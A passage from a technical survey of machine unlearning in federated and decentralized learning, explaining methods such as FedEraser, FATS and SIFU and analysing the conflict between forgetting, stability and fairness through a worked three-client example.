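| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

SCRUB trains the model to keep its old predictions on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set. Langevin unlearning adds noise during both the original training and the unlearning. Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for rare records in most cases across all their methods, tests and datasets.

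Much of this gap existed before unlearning, when the emails with rare codes already leaked 79% more than random ones, probably because the model had memorized them more strongly. Gradient ascent removed 63% of the leakage for emails with rare codes and 53% for random ones, but the rare ones were still easier to detect afterwards because they had leaked more to begin with. A company could therefore reduce the gap by limiting memorization during the original training. Langevin unlearning does this with noise, and the researchers found that it gave the best balance between privacy and quality.

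The results for a larger model, Llama-2-7B, were less consistent. Gradient ascent overcorrected, and the model assigned the forgotten emails a lower probability than a retrained model would, which also reveals the deletion. By one test, the leakage was −0.562 for random emails and −0.464 for those with rare codes, so the random emails were easier to detect. Some of the largest percentage changes in the study come from very small starting values, such as an increase from 0.027 to 0.124.

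"Minority" in this study means records with a rare area code, email domain or year of judgment. It doesn't refer to ethnic or social minorities, though their data may also be rare in a training set. Wei and colleagues recommend running all three tests and reporting the worst result. Their membership tests all apply the same rule to every record. Hayes and colleagues showed that this can miss people at high risk, so even the worst result may understate the risk to some of them.

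## Removing one party's data from a jointly trained model

Nearly all the methods described so far need the forget set, and most also need the retain set. In federated learning, the server holds neither. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* that the server has to work from indirect evidence, such as the updates, which may not fully show how the unwanted data affected the model.

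The updates also build on one another, which is why deleting hospital C's updates in the earlier three-hospital example left the predicted stay at 3.12 days instead of the retrained model's 3.50. Over hundreds of rounds, each client comes to influence every other client's updates.

Clients may also be unable or unwilling to help with unlearning. Phones go offline, and a hospital that leaves may have closed, deleted its records or be in dispute with its partners. The remaining clients have little reason to spend computing time removing another client's data. Ng and colleagues also warn that a malicious client could request unlearning to weaken the model, for instance by withdrawing examples of a class that the others need.

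### Clients, classes and single records

In *client removal*, hospital C leaves the group and everything it contributed has to be removed. In *sample removal*, one of hospital B's patients asks to have their data erased while B stays in the group. In *class removal*, the group wants to remove a whole category from the model, such as a diagnosis that doctors no longer use.

The type of request affects who can help. B still has its patient's record and a reason to cooperate, so it can do some of the unlearning itself. When C leaves, it takes the forget set with it. Removing a class doesn't require knowing whose data the model learned the class from. Ng and colleagues describe a method for image networks that finds the internal channels most specific to a class and removes them.

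In *Class-wise Federated Unlearning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use "class" more narrowly, to mean one client's records of a class. The model may still recognize the class from other clients' examples. To remove the records, the client trains the model on them with meaningless labels from untrained networks. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for other data. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that a method for small targets can be extended to larger ones, but not necessarily the other way round.

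### Starting again or replaying old updates

The simplest way to remove a client is to train again without it. The server doesn't have to store anything, and the result is exact, but all the remaining clients have to return with their data and repeat every round. SISA, which retrains only one of many separate models, helps little here. Li and colleagues note that splitting up the training saves little time when the data are already spread across clients. The clients train at the same time, so a round with fewer of them takes about as long.

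Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, presented the first method designed to avoid full retraining. With their method, FedEraser, the server saves each client's update at regular intervals during training, for instance every second round. When a client leaves, the server discards that client's updates and replays the others:

1. It returns to the initial model, which no client had influenced, and adds the average of the remaining clients' first updates.
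2. It sends the rebuilt model to those clients, who train on it briefly and return new updates.
3. It gives each client's next stored update the direction of the new one but keeps the old length.
4. It averages the corrected updates, adds them to the model and goes back to step 2.

The correction in step 3 is

U_corrected = ‖U_old‖ · U_new / ‖U_new‖

where ‖U‖ is the length of an update. With a single weight, an update can only point up or down. Suppose the three hospitals train for a third round, starting from 4.65 days. A's patients stay 4 days on average, so its update is −0.325, while B's is +0.675. When the server replays this round without C, the rebuilt model is at 3.12. A's new update now points up, so FedEraser changes −0.325 to +0.325, and the model ends at 3.56 days. Deleting C's updates without any correction would give 3.13, and retraining would give 4.08. FedEraser gets closer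 to retraining but doesn't reach it, because the lengths still come from a run in which C took part.

FedEraser doesn't need the departing client to take part, but the remaining clients have to train again. Liu and colleagues recommend saving every second update and doing half the usual local training. They expect a fourfold speed-up because each setting should halve the work. They tested the method on small networks that classified incomes, shoppers, handwritten digits and small photographs.

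Storage limits the method to small models and small groups. An update to a network with 1.66 million weights takes up about 7 megabytes, so saving 50 rounds from 10 clients takes about 3 gigabytes. The same number of updates to a language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take 7 terabytes. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024) says that storing every update is often infeasible for large models or millions of clients, and describes variants that compress the updates or save only the most important ones. FedRecover, described in the survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024), uses the stored updates to estimate what clients would have sent during retraining.

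Stored updates are also a privacy risk, because an outsider can sometimes work out a client's data from them. FedEraser can't run on systems that encrypt individual updates.

### Letting the departing client do the work

Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, avoid storing old updates by having the departing client unlearn its own data. Their method is meant for small groups of organisations, such as hospitals or banks:

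1. The departing client subtracts its own last model from the shared one, which leaves the average of the other clients' models. This average is the reference model.
2. Starting from the reference, the client runs gradient ascent to make the error on its own data as large as possible. If a step takes the weights more than a distance δ from the reference, the client moves them back to that limit.
3. It sends the result to the server, and the remaining clients train from there for a few ordinary rounds.

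With N clients of equal size, the reference is

w_ref = (N · w − w_i) / (N − 1)

where w is the shared model and w_i is the departing client's last model. The three hospitals have different shares, so C would calculate (4.65 − 0.1 × 11.55) / 0.9 = 3.88 days. This is still above the retrained model's 3.50, because some of C's influence remains in the other hospitals' updates. Gradient ascent then moves the prediction away from C's average of 20 days. If δ is one day, it stops at 2.88, and further rounds by A and B move it toward 4.67, the right answer for their patients.

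The distance limit prevents the collapse that unlimited gradient ascent causes in language models. Halimi and colleagues set the limit to a third of the average distance between the reference model and a randomly initialized network.

To test whether the model had forgotten a client, they planted a *backdoor* in that client's data. In one setup with five clients, the departing client added a small pixel pattern to 66% of its pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. The shared model learned to give that label to any picture with the pattern. If unlearning removes the client's influence, the pattern should no longer trigger the wrong label, and accuracy on ordinary pictures should stay high.

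The tests used a network with 1.66 million weights on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). On all three, the method came close to retraining in both backdoor removal and accuracy on ordinary pictures. On MNIST, after the remaining clients trained for one round, accuracy was 95.3% and the backdoor worked on 11.4% of marked pictures. Retraining took more than five rounds to match that.

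To reach 98.13% accuracy on MNIST, the clients sent 167 megabytes of updates, compared with 453 for retraining. For a network of this size, that is about 6 rounds instead of 17. This is a 2.7-fold reduction, smaller than the 5- to 24-fold reductions given in the paper's introduction. In a second test, where the departing client had mirrored many of its pictures instead of planting a backdoor, the clients sent 1.8 to 5.8 times less data than retraining required.

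The departing client has to cooperate and still have its data when it asks to be forgotten. That rules out a company that has gone bankrupt, or a hospital that has already erased the records as its patients demanded. The remaining clients also have to trust the model the departing client sends, because they all continue training from it, and a hostile client could use it to plant a new backdoor.

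### Subtraction and repair

A 2022 method by Wu, Zhu and Mitra runs entirely on the server, which subtracts the departing client's stored updates from the final model. This damages the model, because other clients' later updates had built on the subtracted ones. The server then repairs it by *distillation*, training it to imitate the old model's predictions. According to Halimi and colleagues, the server needs the stored updates from every round and some extra unlabelled data.

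The old model still contains the influence to be removed, so copying its predictions can bring that influence back. In the hospital example, subtraction lowers the prediction from 4.65 days to about 2.8, but imitating the old model would return it to 4.65. Distillation is safe only if the departing client's influence doesn't show in the old model's answers to the server's data. A backdoor meets this condition because it needs a pattern that ordinary pictures don't contain, but most of what an honest hospital contributes would show in those answers.

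A later section covers three newer methods, FedQUIT, FUPareto and FedShard, and what they cost in accuracy and fairness.

### Exact removal by using each client rarely

None of these shortcuts comes with a proof that the client's influence is gone. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, achieve exact unlearning by training in such a way that most removals require no change at all. Their method, FATS, works like this:

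1. In each of R rounds, the server draws K of the M clients at random. Each of them takes E training steps, using a random batch of b of its N records at every step.
2. The server logs which clients took part, and each client logs which records it used.
3. When somebody asks for a removal, the server or client checks the log. If training never used that client or record, the model stays as it is.
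4. Otherwise, training restarts from the first point where it was used, with new random draws from what remains.

Step 3 is exact because the random draws that happened to miss the client are just as random as draws made without it. The chance that a removal triggers retraining is at most

ρ_C = K · R / M for a client, and ρ_S = b · K · R · E / (M · N) for a record.

Suppose 1,000 phones hold 600 records each, and the server draws 10 phones per round for 50 rounds. Then ρ_C is 0.5, so at least half of all phones can leave without retraining. If each phone takes 5 steps per round on 60 records each, ρ_S is 0.25.

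Using less data per step limits how well the model can learn. Tao and colleagues prove a bound on how far training stays from a stationary point, and one term in the bound doesn't shrink with longer training. That term is proportional to 1/√(ρ_S · M · N), so halving ρ_S makes it about 41% larger. The term doesn't depend on ρ_C, so a system with enough records per client can make client removals rare with little harm to learning. The proof covers neural networks and clients whose data differ.

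In tests on six image and text datasets, FATS was about as accurate as ordinary federated averaging. When clients were removed from a model trained on handwritten characters, the longest average unlearning time was less than half that of retraining. The researchers removed 5 or 10 clients or records at once in their main tests, because a single request might not have triggered any retraining.

FATS suits a large group of phones much better than a few hospitals. If ten hospitals train for 50 rounds and the server draws only one per round, the chance that a given hospital is never drawn is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. So if a hospital left, the server would almost always have to retrain the model, usually from an early round.

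### Rolling back and continuing

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, offer a certificate instead of exact removal, and their method also works when every client takes part in every round. During training, the server calculates Δ, how much each round's average update would have changed without a given client. It then adds these up over the n rounds so far:

Ψ(n) = Σ B^(k(n − 1 − s)) · Δ(s), for rounds s = 0 to n − 1

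Here k is the number of local training steps per round, and B describes how a small difference between two models grows or shrinks with each step. Ψ is an upper limit on the distance between the joint model and one trained without the client. When the client leaves, the server finds the latest saved model for which the planned noise can hide a difference of Ψ, adds the noise to that model, and continues training with the remaining clients.

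In the hospital example, C's data raised the average by 0.77 days in each of the first two rounds. Each round also halves any difference from earlier rounds, so Ψ after two rounds is 0.77/2 + 0.77 = 1.15, which equals the gap between the joint model at 4.65 and the retrained one at 3.50. With ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000, hiding this gap takes noise with a standard deviation of 5 days. If the hospitals accept at most 3.5 days of noise, the server must go back to the model from the first round, when Ψ was 0.77. The noise needed is large because C is one of only three clients, but it halves with each later round.

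The server needs to keep only a running total for each client and one old model for each client that may want to leave. The departing client does nothing, and the others only train as usual. The method also handles a series of departures by going back to an earlier point in training each time.

The proof covers neural networks, but for them B is greater than 1, so old contributions count for more with every step. If B is 1.01 and clients take 10 steps per round, a contribution from the first of 50 rounds counts 131 times as much as an equal one from the last. The server may then have to go back almost to the start of training, which saves little work compared with retraining.

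### No server to coordinate the removal

Some groups train without a central server, with clients sending models directly to one another. No one then has a complete record of the training or can order the others to take part in unlearning. Two recent methods provide certificates of unlearning for this case.

Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, consider a network in which a single copy of the model moves at random from client to client, and each client trains it briefly. In their method, RR-DU, a client that wants some of its records forgotten runs a noisy step of gradient ascent on them whenever the model arrives, and keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the original model. The other clients train as usual, without noise, because their data don't include the forgotten records. The certificate limits what any one other client can learn from the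 messages it sees, but doesn't cover clients that pool the messages they see.

They compare this with a network that trains with differential privacy, in which noise at every step hides each client's data in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that network's guaranteed deletion capacity, the number of records it can forget while staying accurate, is proportional to

√(N / d)

where N is now the number of clients, also called nodes, and d is the number of weights. For a model trained in one place, the capacity depends on the total number of records instead. The number of nodes matters because the model usually passes through several others before a given client sees it, and more nodes mean more mixing. More records per node make no difference. If ten hospitals each collect ten times as many patients, this guarantee doesn't improve at all, and doubling it takes about four times as many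 hospitals. With 10 nodes and 10,000 weights, √(N/d) is only 0.03, so the guarantee may not cover even one record. The true capacity could be higher, since the formula gives only a guaranteed minimum.

RR-DU's noise doesn't have to grow with the number of deleted records. Its guaranteed capacity, again ignoring constants, is

(γ − A) · n_u / L if A is less than γ, and zero otherwise.

Here γ is the error the group will accept, A is the error from noise and incomplete training, L is the largest possible gradient, and n_u is the number of records held by the client making the request. If γ is 0.01, A is 0.004 and L is 0.2, a hospital with 10,000 patient records can delete 300, and one with 20,000 can delete 600. Adding hospitals reduces A, but once A is small, adding more hardly increases the number of records a hospital can delete.

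In this example, the capacity is 3% of the hospital's own records, however large the hospital is. Deleting all of them would require γ − A to be at least L. The result is therefore useful when a few of a participating hospital's patients ask for erasure, but it is of little use when a whole hospital leaves.

Lamri and Maniatakos tested RR-DU with ten clients, one of which had planted a backdoor using 1,000 poisoned pictures. After unlearning, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 88% to 89% of ordinary pictures correctly, about the same as after retraining. Two methods based on differential privacy reached only 50% to 55% and left much of the backdoor in place. The noise reduced accuracy less on MNIST, where RR-DU reached about 99% and decentralized differential privacy reached 96.7%.

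The proof assumes a known limit on the size of the gradients, but the researchers chose that limit by trying several values. The stated ε of 1 holds only if the gradients stay within that limit. All clients in the tests had similar data. The theory covers one client leaving at a time, in a network that doesn't change.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, study networks in which all clients train at once and average their models with their neighbours'. They build on the Newton step from earlier certified methods:

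1. The client with the deletion request estimates how its model would change without the deleted records, using their gradients and the curvature of the error.
2. It adds noise to this correction and sends it to its neighbours, who pass it on until everyone has it.
3. Each of the N clients adds 1/N of the correction to its own model, because repeated averaging has spread each client's influence almost evenly over the network.
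4. The clients can then train for one more round to recover lost accuracy.

An earlier certified method, PDUDT, stored old gradients and needed up to 200 further rounds. Wu and colleagues' method requires neither, and it approximates the curvature so that storage grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square. But before an entire client can be removed, that client must collect curvature information from all the others.

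In one test, ten clients in a ring each deleted 10% of their data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with similar data on every client and then with uneven data.

| Data and model | Retrained, similar data | Unlearned, similar data | Retrained, uneven data | Unlearned, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), small network | 84.2 | 84.4 | 82.4 | 81.1 |
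| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 45.1 |

Unlearning took about 97% less time than retraining. It had little effect on accuracy for the two easier tasks, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with similar data and 6.6 with uneven data. The results with uneven data varied by several points between runs, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the approximations. The proof requires a convex error function, so its guarantee covers only the logistic regression in the first row, not the ResNet-18, which lost accuracy.

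### What a departed client can check

A hospital that has left usually has its own records and perhaps an old copy of the model. It may be able to query the new model, but it can't retrain a model for comparison because it doesn't have the other clients' data. The server can't run the usual tests on the forgotten data either, because it never had that data.

The hospital could test the new model on its old records, but a good score proves little if other clients have similar patients. Halimi and colleagues had this problem with their mirrored pictures. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without the departing client's pictures still got 71.14% of mirrored pictures right, about the same as for ordinary ones, so they dropped that test.

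A planted marker makes the test clearer. *Blockchain-enabled Trustworthy Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a 2022 method by Gao and colleagues that puts a watermark or fingerprint on the models of the clients to be removed, then compares performance on marked data before and after unlearning. If a model with ten classes still gives the planted label to 40 of 50 marked pictures, the client has good evidence that its influence remains. But the client must plan this before training, and its partners may reasonably treat a secret marker as an attack.

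If the marker stops working, the client learns much less, because markers can fade without any unlearning. In one of Lamri and Maniatakos's tests, ten clients continued training without the poisoned pictures. The backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.9%, about what guessing gives, compared with 11.2% for RR-DU without noise. In their main comparison, continued training left the rate at 25% to 30%, so the result depends on the set-up. A server could also remove the marker but keep everything else the client contributed.

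Membership inference needs no marker, but the strongest versions need many comparison models, and weaker ones may detect nothing. Tao and colleagues report attack accuracies between 48% and 53% for retraining, FATS and a faster approximate method, compared with 50% for guessing. Their table doesn't include the models before unlearning, so a weak attack could have produced the same figures.

A result from Wu and colleagues shows how such a test can miss a failure. They removed every picture of the digit 0 from a model trained on MNIST. A model retrained without them scored 77.7%, down from about 86% for a model trained on all ten digits, as expected if it got every 0 wrong. The unlearned model scored 84.0%, so it probably still recognized most zeros. Yet the membership attack was right only 52.6% of the time on the unlearned model, slightly less than on the retrained one.

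A certificate doesn't solve this problem for the departed client, because it applies only if the others followed the procedure. With FATS, a client knows whether it took part in training, and therefore whether its departure should trigger retraining, but it can't see whether the server retrains. With SIFU, the client would have to trust the server's record of the client's contributions and trust that the server added the noise it says it did.

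## Why forgetting, accuracy and fairness conflict when the parties' data differ

A joint model is a compromise between the clients' data, so removing one client, even perfectly, changes the model for everyone who stays. Some of the remaining clients gain and others may lose. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning: A Perspective of Stability and Fairness*, proposed three measures of these effects and tried to prove that they conflict. Two of their proofs contain errors, but some of the conflict is real, and a much simpler argument establishes part of it.

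### Three measures and three clients

Before anyone leaves, the clients look for the weights that minimize their average loss F(w) = Σ p_i f_i(w), where f_i is client i's loss and p_i its share. Call the best weights w_all. After a departure, the remaining clients have their own average, F_rem(w) = Σ p'_i f_i(w), with their shares scaled up so that they add up to 1 again. Its lowest point is w_rem. For any model w that an unlearning method produces, the three measures are

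V(w) = F_rem(w) − F_rem(w_rem)

S(w) = F(w) − F(w_all)

Q(w) = Σ p'_i · |Δ_i − Δ̄|, where Δ_i = f_i(w) − f_i(w_all)

V, for verification, measures how much worse the model is for the remaining clients than the best one they could have. S, for stability, measures how much the loss has risen for the original group, including the client that left. Q measures fairness among the remaining clients as the average distance between each client's change in loss, Δ_i, and the mean change, Δ̄. Lower values are better for all three.

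Suppose three clients of equal size train a model with a single weight w. Each client's loss is (w − a)²/2, where a is the best weight for that client. Client 0 has a = 0, client 2 has a = 2 and client 10 has a = 10. The best joint model has w = 4, the average of the three values, and the clients' losses there are 8, 2 and 18.

If client 10 leaves, the best model for the other two is 1. Client 0's loss falls by 7.5 and client 2's by 1.5. The mean change is −4.5, and each client's change differs from it by 3, so Q is 3. The table shows the result of each possible departure if the server moves the model all the way to the new optimum, where V is 0.

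| Who leaves | New optimum | Losses of those who stay | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 10 | 1 | client 0: 8 → 0.5; client 2: 2 → 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Client 0 | 6 | client 2: 2 → 8; client 10: 18 → 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Client 2 | 5 | client 0: 8 → 12.5; client 10: 18 → 12.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Client 10's departure is the most disruptive as measured by S but the least disruptive as measured by Q. Both of its former partners gain, and Q is above 0 only because they gain by different amounts. When client 0 leaves, client 2's loss quadruples, although client 2 had no part in the request.

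S and Q disagree because they depend on different distances. In this example, the model moves by

w_all − w_rem = p_J · (a_J − w_rem)

where p_J is the departing client's share and a_J its best value. S is half the square of that movement. Q is the size of the movement multiplied by half the gap between the two clients who stay. Client 10's departure moves the model by 3, but clients 0 and 2 are only 2 apart. Client 0's departure moves it by 2, and the clients it leaves behind are 8 apart. A client whose best value matched the average of the others could leave without moving the model at all.

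The formula also shows that the conflict weakens as the number of clients grows. With three equal clients, removing one that is 9 away from the others' optimum moves the model by 3, and S is 4.5. With ten clients, the model moves by 0.9 and S is about 0.4. With a thousand, S is about 0.00004. Q shrinks more slowly because it is proportional to the movement, while S is proportional to its square. The conflict is therefore mostly a problem when a few hospitals or banks with very different data train together. Removing a single phone among millions hardly matters, unless a million similar phones leave with it.

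### Why V and S can't both be zero

Assume that both averages, F and F_rem, are strongly convex (bowl-shaped), with a curvature of at least μ. At a distance d from its lowest point, such a bowl has risen by at least μd²/2. Applied to each average, this gives

V(w) ≥ (μ/2) · ‖w − w_rem‖²

S(w) ≥ (μ/2) · ‖w − w_all‖²

A model can't be at both lowest points unless they coincide. The sum of its squared distances to the two is smallest halfway between them, where it is half the square of the distance separating them. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives

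V(w) + S(w) ≥ (μ/4) · ‖w_all − w_rem‖²

In the example, μ is 1. After client 10 leaves, the old and new optima are 3 apart, so V + S must be at least 9/4 = 2.25. The halfway model, at 2.5, reaches this minimum with V = S = 1.125. Keeping the old model or moving to the new optimum gives V + S = 4.5. After client 0 leaves, the minimum is 1, and the halfway model reaches it at 5.

The bound holds for every possible unlearning method because it depends only on the final model. But forgetting doesn't have to make the model worse for the people who still use it.

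### Whose loss goes up

S combines the departing client's loss with everyone else's:

S = p_J · (change in the departing client's loss) + (1 − p_J) · (average change for those who stay)

When client 10 leaves and the model moves to 1, client 10's loss rises from 18 to 40.5, while the average loss of the other two falls by 4.5. So S = 22.5/3 − 4.5 × 2/3 = 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. The whole increase comes from a client that may no longer use the model. The same is true whenever the model moves all the way to w_rem, because w_rem minimizes the remaining clients' average loss, so the move can't raise that average.

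A high S is still a drawback if the model will be used on more data like the departing client's. In the earlier hospital example, such data came from the few patients at the other two hospitals who needed long rehabilitation. These patients are a small part of their own hospitals' data, so V barely changes when the forecasts for them get worse.

If the departing client was an attacker, however, unlearning is meant to raise its loss. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) describes tests with 64 clients, one of which trains on deliberately wrong labels. In these tests, lower accuracy on that client's data counts as better forgetting, but under S it would count as damage. Before using S as a target, a group has to decide whether it still wants the model to work well on data like the departing client's.

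The measures also leave out any accuracy the remaining clients lose on new cases because the model trains on fewer records, since they compare losses only on data the clients already have. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients and one leaves. The best weights hardly change, so V, S and Q are all close to 0. But the remaining hospital's model is now based on half as many patients, so its predictions for new patients will probably be less reliable.

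### Equal changes or equal losses

After client 0 leaves and the model moves to 6, the losses of the two remaining clients change from 2 and 18 to 8 each. By one common definition of fairness, the model is now perfectly fair. Yet Q is 8, the highest value in the table, and the only way to reduce it to 0 is to keep the old model and its unequal losses.

Q measures whether the clients' losses changed by the same amount, so using it to judge fairness treats the old model as the fair starting point. One argument for this is that the clients agreed to the old model, and client 2 can reasonably object if its loss rises because another client left. But keeping Q at 0 preserves any existing inequality between the clients. Q would also be 0 if both losses rose by 100, so it means little unless the losses are reported with it.

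The rival idea, *egalitarian fairness*, is that the final losses should be as even as possible, whatever they were before. *FUPareto* (2026) applies a version of it to unlearning. The method treats the remaining clients' losses as a vector and measures its angle from the direction in which all losses are equal. For clients 2 and 10 alone, the angle is about 39° with the old model and 0° with the new one. The move from 4 to 6 is therefore an improvement by FUPareto's measure but harmful by Q.

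Gao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does egalitarian fairness lead to instability* that equalizing performance may reduce accuracy for clients with plenty of data to help those with less, and that the data-rich clients may then leave for another group. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) adds that egalitarian fairness can pull the model toward a client with noisy data, because that client has the largest loss. If client 10's values came from a broken instrument, moving the model from 4 to 6 would equalize the losses but give client 2 a worse model for no good reason.

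A model can also be fair in the sense that no group of clients would do much better by training without the rest. This is called *core-stability*, and the threshold for "much better" depends on the size of the group. In the example, clients 0 and 2 could cut their losses from 8 and 2 to 0.5 each by training without client 10, so they had a motive to break away before anyone asked for unlearning.

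*Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) compares egalitarian fairness with proportional fairness, under which a client with four times as many records as another would have a quarter of the other's error. The two are the same when clients are equal in size, as they are here. The paper also proves, for its own model of learning, that if all clients share a single model and the small clients have more error than proportional fairness allows, at least one client would do better by training alone.

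One departure can therefore set off another. Clients train together because each has too little data to do well alone, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose client 2 could reach a loss of 5 by itself and client 10 could reach only 20. Both benefit from the original three-way model, which gives them losses of 2 and 18 respectively. After client 0 leaves and the server retrains perfectly, both have a loss of 8. This is better for client 10, but client 2 would now do better alone, and if it leaves too, client 10's loss rises to 20. *FedShard* (2025) treats this kind of cascade as a fairness problem in its own right, and the next section describes how the paper measures it.

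None of these definitions covers fairness between groups of people, such as men and women, which an earlier section discussed. A hospital's loss can stay the same while its predictions get worse for a minority of its patients, and neither Q nor the egalitarian measures would show this.

### Two errors in the published bounds

Shao and colleagues wanted to prove that forgetting conflicts with fairness as well as with stability. Their theorem gives the bound

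2V + Q ≥ C_q

where C_q is a constant that doesn't depend on the unlearning method. When client 0 leaves, C_q is 8. The table follows the model from its old position to the new optimum.

| Model w | V | S | Q | 2V + Q | Loss of client 2 | Loss of client 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (old model) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 (new optimum) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

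The theorem requires 2V + Q to be at least 8 in every row, but it is 4 for the old model and 5 for the halfway model. The bound fails for every model from 4 up to the new optimum and holds only at the optimum itself.

The proof in the appendix has no further condition that would exclude the example. It relies on the fact that the average of the clients' separate minimum losses is never higher than the minimum of their average loss, but it applies this inequality in the wrong direction. In the example, the separate minimums are both 0, because each client can have its own best value, while the lowest average loss they can reach with a shared value is 8. With the step corrected, the proof shows only that 2V + Q ≥ 0, which is always true because neither V nor Q can be negative.

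The paper's lower bound on S has a separate error. Its proof flips the sign of a term containing G², where G is a limit on the size of the gradients. If client 10 leaves and the server takes one gradient step of size 1 on the remaining clients' loss, the model moves from 4 to 1. S is then 4.5, but the printed formula gives a minimum of 13.5. The bound on V + S derived above doesn't use this formula, so V and S still conflict.

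Forgetting and fairness do conflict in the example, and a corrected bound is easy to find for losses of this shape. Q is the distance from the old model multiplied by h, half the gap between the two remaining clients, and √(2V) is the distance to the new optimum. The two distances together can't be shorter than the path between the old model and the new optimum, so

Q(w) + h · √(2V(w)) ≥ Q(w_rem)

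Without client 0, h is 4 and the right-hand side is 8. The left-hand side is also 8 for all three models: 0 + 4 × 2 for the old model, 4 + 4 × 1 for the halfway model and 8 + 0 for the new optimum. So each step toward forgetting makes the changes more unequal, at a fixed rate that depends on how much the remaining clients differ.

Differences in clients' data don't always make forgetting unfair. Suppose the model has two weights, and the three clients' best values are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). The joint optimum is (0, 1). If the client at (0, 3) leaves, the optimum moves to (0, 0), and both remaining clients' losses fall from 1 to 0.5. V and Q are then both 0, even though the remaining clients' best values for the first weight still differ, because the departure changes only the second weight, for which their best values are the same.

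Therefore, no bound can be positive in every case where the remaining clients differ. A positive bound requires the departure to move the model in a direction on which they disagree. With millions of weights, some movement in such a direction seems likely, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

### Stopping partway

Shao and colleagues also proposed two algorithms for managing these conflicts. One adds a penalty for lost stability to the remaining clients' loss. In its simplest form, such a penalty means minimizing

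F_rem(w) + λ · S(w)

where λ sets how much stability counts. In the three-client example the best model is then (w_rem + λ · w_all) / (1 + λ). After client 10 leaves, λ = 0 gives full forgetting, at 1. With λ = 0.25 the model stops at 1.6, where V is 0.18 and S is 2.88, and with λ = 1 it stops halfway, at 2.5.

Calculating S exactly requires the departing client's data, which the server has never had. The server could instead penalize distance from the old model, which is equivalent in the example because S is half the squared distance. The drawback is that a server that stops halfway deliberately keeps half of client 10's influence, since that client is the only reason the old model is 3 away from the new optimum. Partners who leave on good terms may accept this, but it is hard to reconcile with a legal demand for erasure, which doesn't allow for the tradeoff that λ controls.

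The other algorithm makes fairness a constraint. The server looks for the best model for the remaining clients while keeping the changes in their losses even enough. If client 0 leaves and the limit on Q is 4, the model stops at 5. The server could get the same result by averaging the remaining clients with weights of 0.625 for client 2 and 0.375 for client 10. With a limit of 0, the model can't move, so the strictest version of this fairness rules out any forgetting.

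In the cascade described above, stopping at 5 would keep the group from breaking up, whereas full forgetting would have made client 2 leave. Client 2's loss is 4.5, slightly better than the 5 it could reach alone, and client 10's is 12.5, far better than 20. An egalitarian would still object, because the losses could both have been 8. Half of the departed client's influence also remains in the model, as with the stability penalty.

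Shao and colleagues tested the algorithms with ten clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that the algorithms balanced the trade-offs effectively and that the results confirmed their analysis. The first claim is plausible, because a penalty or constraint should push a model in the intended direction whether or not the theorems are right. The second is too strong, because no experiment can confirm a bound that a three-client example contradicts. The results also contain a small slip, with one value of S printed as 1.42 although the accuracies given with it yield 1.50.

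Ten clients that each hold part of one image collection also differ less than real organisations do. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) draws this distinction and gives each client a different dataset. The next section covers the results.

### Where the picture of bowls breaks down

The V + S bound requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have. *f-FUM* (2026), which presents another federated unlearning method, notes that the weights that minimise a neural network's loss on the retained data may differ from those that retraining would produce. Its own distance guarantees therefore assume that the loss is bowl-shaped near where training ends.

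V is a much weaker test of forgetting when there is no single lowest point. In the three-client example, V = 0 means the model is exactly the retrained one. But a large network can have many sets of weights that suit the remaining clients equally well, and some may still carry the departed client's influence. For example, a backdoor can keep working while V is close to 0, because the remaining clients' pictures don't trigger it.

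Q becomes less reliable too. Two retraining runs might reach the same average loss but divide it differently between client 2 and client 10, so one run would look fairer than the other by chance. To attribute unequal changes to an unlearning method, a developer would have to retrain several times and measure how much Q varies between retraining runs. The departed client can't check either measure, because both depend on losses that only the remaining clients can calculate.

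Developers still use adjustable compromises. The method in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* has a setting, β, that balances removing the departed client's influence against keeping what the model has learned from the others. Smaller values mean stronger forgetting. The tests use values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and vary how unevenly the data are spread over the 64 clients.

The tests use accuracy on the retained data to measure what the model keeps. A single figure can't show which clients end up worse off. After client 0 leaves, client 2's loss rises from 2 to 8, even though the average loss of the two remaining clients falls from 10 to 8.

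## Measured losses in federated systems and who bears them

Most tests of federated unlearning divide one image collection unevenly among the clients. *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* instead gives them images of the same classes from different collections, much as hospitals use different scanners.

In the digit test, three clients had handwritten digits from MNIST, three had photographs of house numbers, and three had low-resolution digits from USPS. In a test with photographs, five clients had small pictures from CIFAR-10 and five had much larger ones from ImageNet, limited to nine classes found in both. Another test combined CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 65 shared classes.

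One client asked the group to remove its examples of the first class, which in the digit test was the digit 0. The researchers tried three methods:

- *Deletion*: the client deletes the examples and trains again on its other data.
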